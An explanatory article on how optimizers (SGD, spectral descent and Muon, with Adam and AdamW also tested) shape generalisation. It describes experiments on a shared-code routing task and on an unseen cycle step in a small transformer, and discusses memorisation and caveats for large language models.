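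The task has seven input sources and seven output sources. Each input source represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of four vectors, and the network must produce the output vector for the given number. Each input source has its own linear encoder, each output source has its own linear decoder, and all of them share a linear hidden layer of 64 × 64 weights. Each input source is paired with only two output sources during training, so training covers 14 of the 49 possible pairs.

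Both SGD and spectral descent fitted the 14 training pairs perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right outputs for the 35 unseen pairs, while the spectral network got most of them wrong. The SGD network's hidden layer had a rank of about 4, which is all that a shared code for four numbers needs. The spectral network's hidden layer had a much higher effective rank, which is consistent with separate routes for different pairs.

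SGD favours the common code because all 14 training pairs contribute gradient to it, whereas a private route receives gradient from only one pair. The advantage compounds because, as in the linear theory, a route with larger weights grows faster. If the growth rate were proportional to the number of pairs a route serves, a private route would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in the time the common code took to grow a thousandfold. Once the common code fits the training pairs, little error remains to make the private routes grow.

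Spectral descent removes this head start by taking an equal step in each direction, regardless of how many pairs depend on it. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that the outcome then depends on other conditions, such as the random starting weights.

The same property helps with rare facts. A rare fact and a private route both receive little gradient because few examples support them, and spectral descent speeds up both. This helps if the weakly supported direction contains something the network could not otherwise learn, but hurts if it duplicates a rule that already covers the example. A high effective rank can therefore be a good or a bad sign. It was associated with better transfer in Ruan and colleagues' study and with memorisation here.

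### An unseen step around a cycle

The routing experiment used a linear network and simplified Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues also tested full Muon on a small transformer that had to predict each next number in a sequence. The numbers run from 1 to 8 and then start again, and each sequence moves by a fixed step. Starting from 1, a step of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, and a step of −2 gives 1, 7, 5, 3, 1.

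The training sequences had steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. A network could continue a sequence with a step of −2 if it had learned to find the difference between the last two numbers and add it again, but not if it had learned the five steps separately.

The transformer trained with SGD predicted the −2 sequences almost as well as those with a step of 2. The one trained with Muon did poorly on them, although it had learned the training steps. Adam and AdamW failed too. The result was the same when the researchers withheld −1 instead of −2, or gave each layer three or four attention heads instead of two. (A head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel.)

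Differences in the weights may explain this. In the SGD network, one head contributed more than the other, and the solution had a low rank. Muon used both heads more equally, which may have led the network to store related steps in different places. Dragutinović and colleagues support this with a simplified linear model of attention, in which gradient flow learns one head at a time and spectral descent learns them all at once. Suppose two heads start equally small and learn input directions whose variances differ by a factor of eight. With long input sequences, gradient flow takes about 64 times as long to start learning the weaker direction as the stronger one, but spectral descent takes only twice as long to finish learning it.

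Further experiments fit this explanation, though not perfectly. Introducing the steps gradually did not help Muon, and neither did weight decay. But the network did learn the unseen step when it was trained with AdamW and its heads were allowed to start learning one after another. Its success varied a lot with the learning rate.

SGD's advantage on this task is fragile. It disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues made any one of these changes:

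- They replaced the squared error with cross-entropy.
- They added layer normalisation, which rescales the activations at each position.
- They added feed-forward layers.
- They reduced the rank of each head from 12 to 8 or 4.

Standard language models use cross-entropy, normalisation and feed-forward layers, so the result may not apply to them. SGD also needed a learning rate five times as high in the first layer as in the second to learn the task at all. The experiment shows that SGD can find a shared rule that Muon and Adam miss, but not that this is common in transformers.

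### The choice for large transformers

There is some evidence that GPT-2, a standard language model, also memorises more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD (Liu, Wang and Zhang, cited by Dragutinović and colleagues). This fits the routing result, but it doesn't measure reliance on spurious features. Memorisation can help a shortcut survive if the network memorises only the exceptions, as in Puli and colleagues' linear model, but some tasks require it, such as recalling rare biographical facts.

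SGD is rarely practical for large transformers. Ruan and colleagues left it out of their GPT-2 experiments because it trains such models poorly, and Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that no one yet knows how to use it at large scale because training becomes unstable. People who train these models therefore mostly choose between Adam and Muon. The cycle task does not help them choose, since SGD succeeded on it but Adam and Muon both failed.
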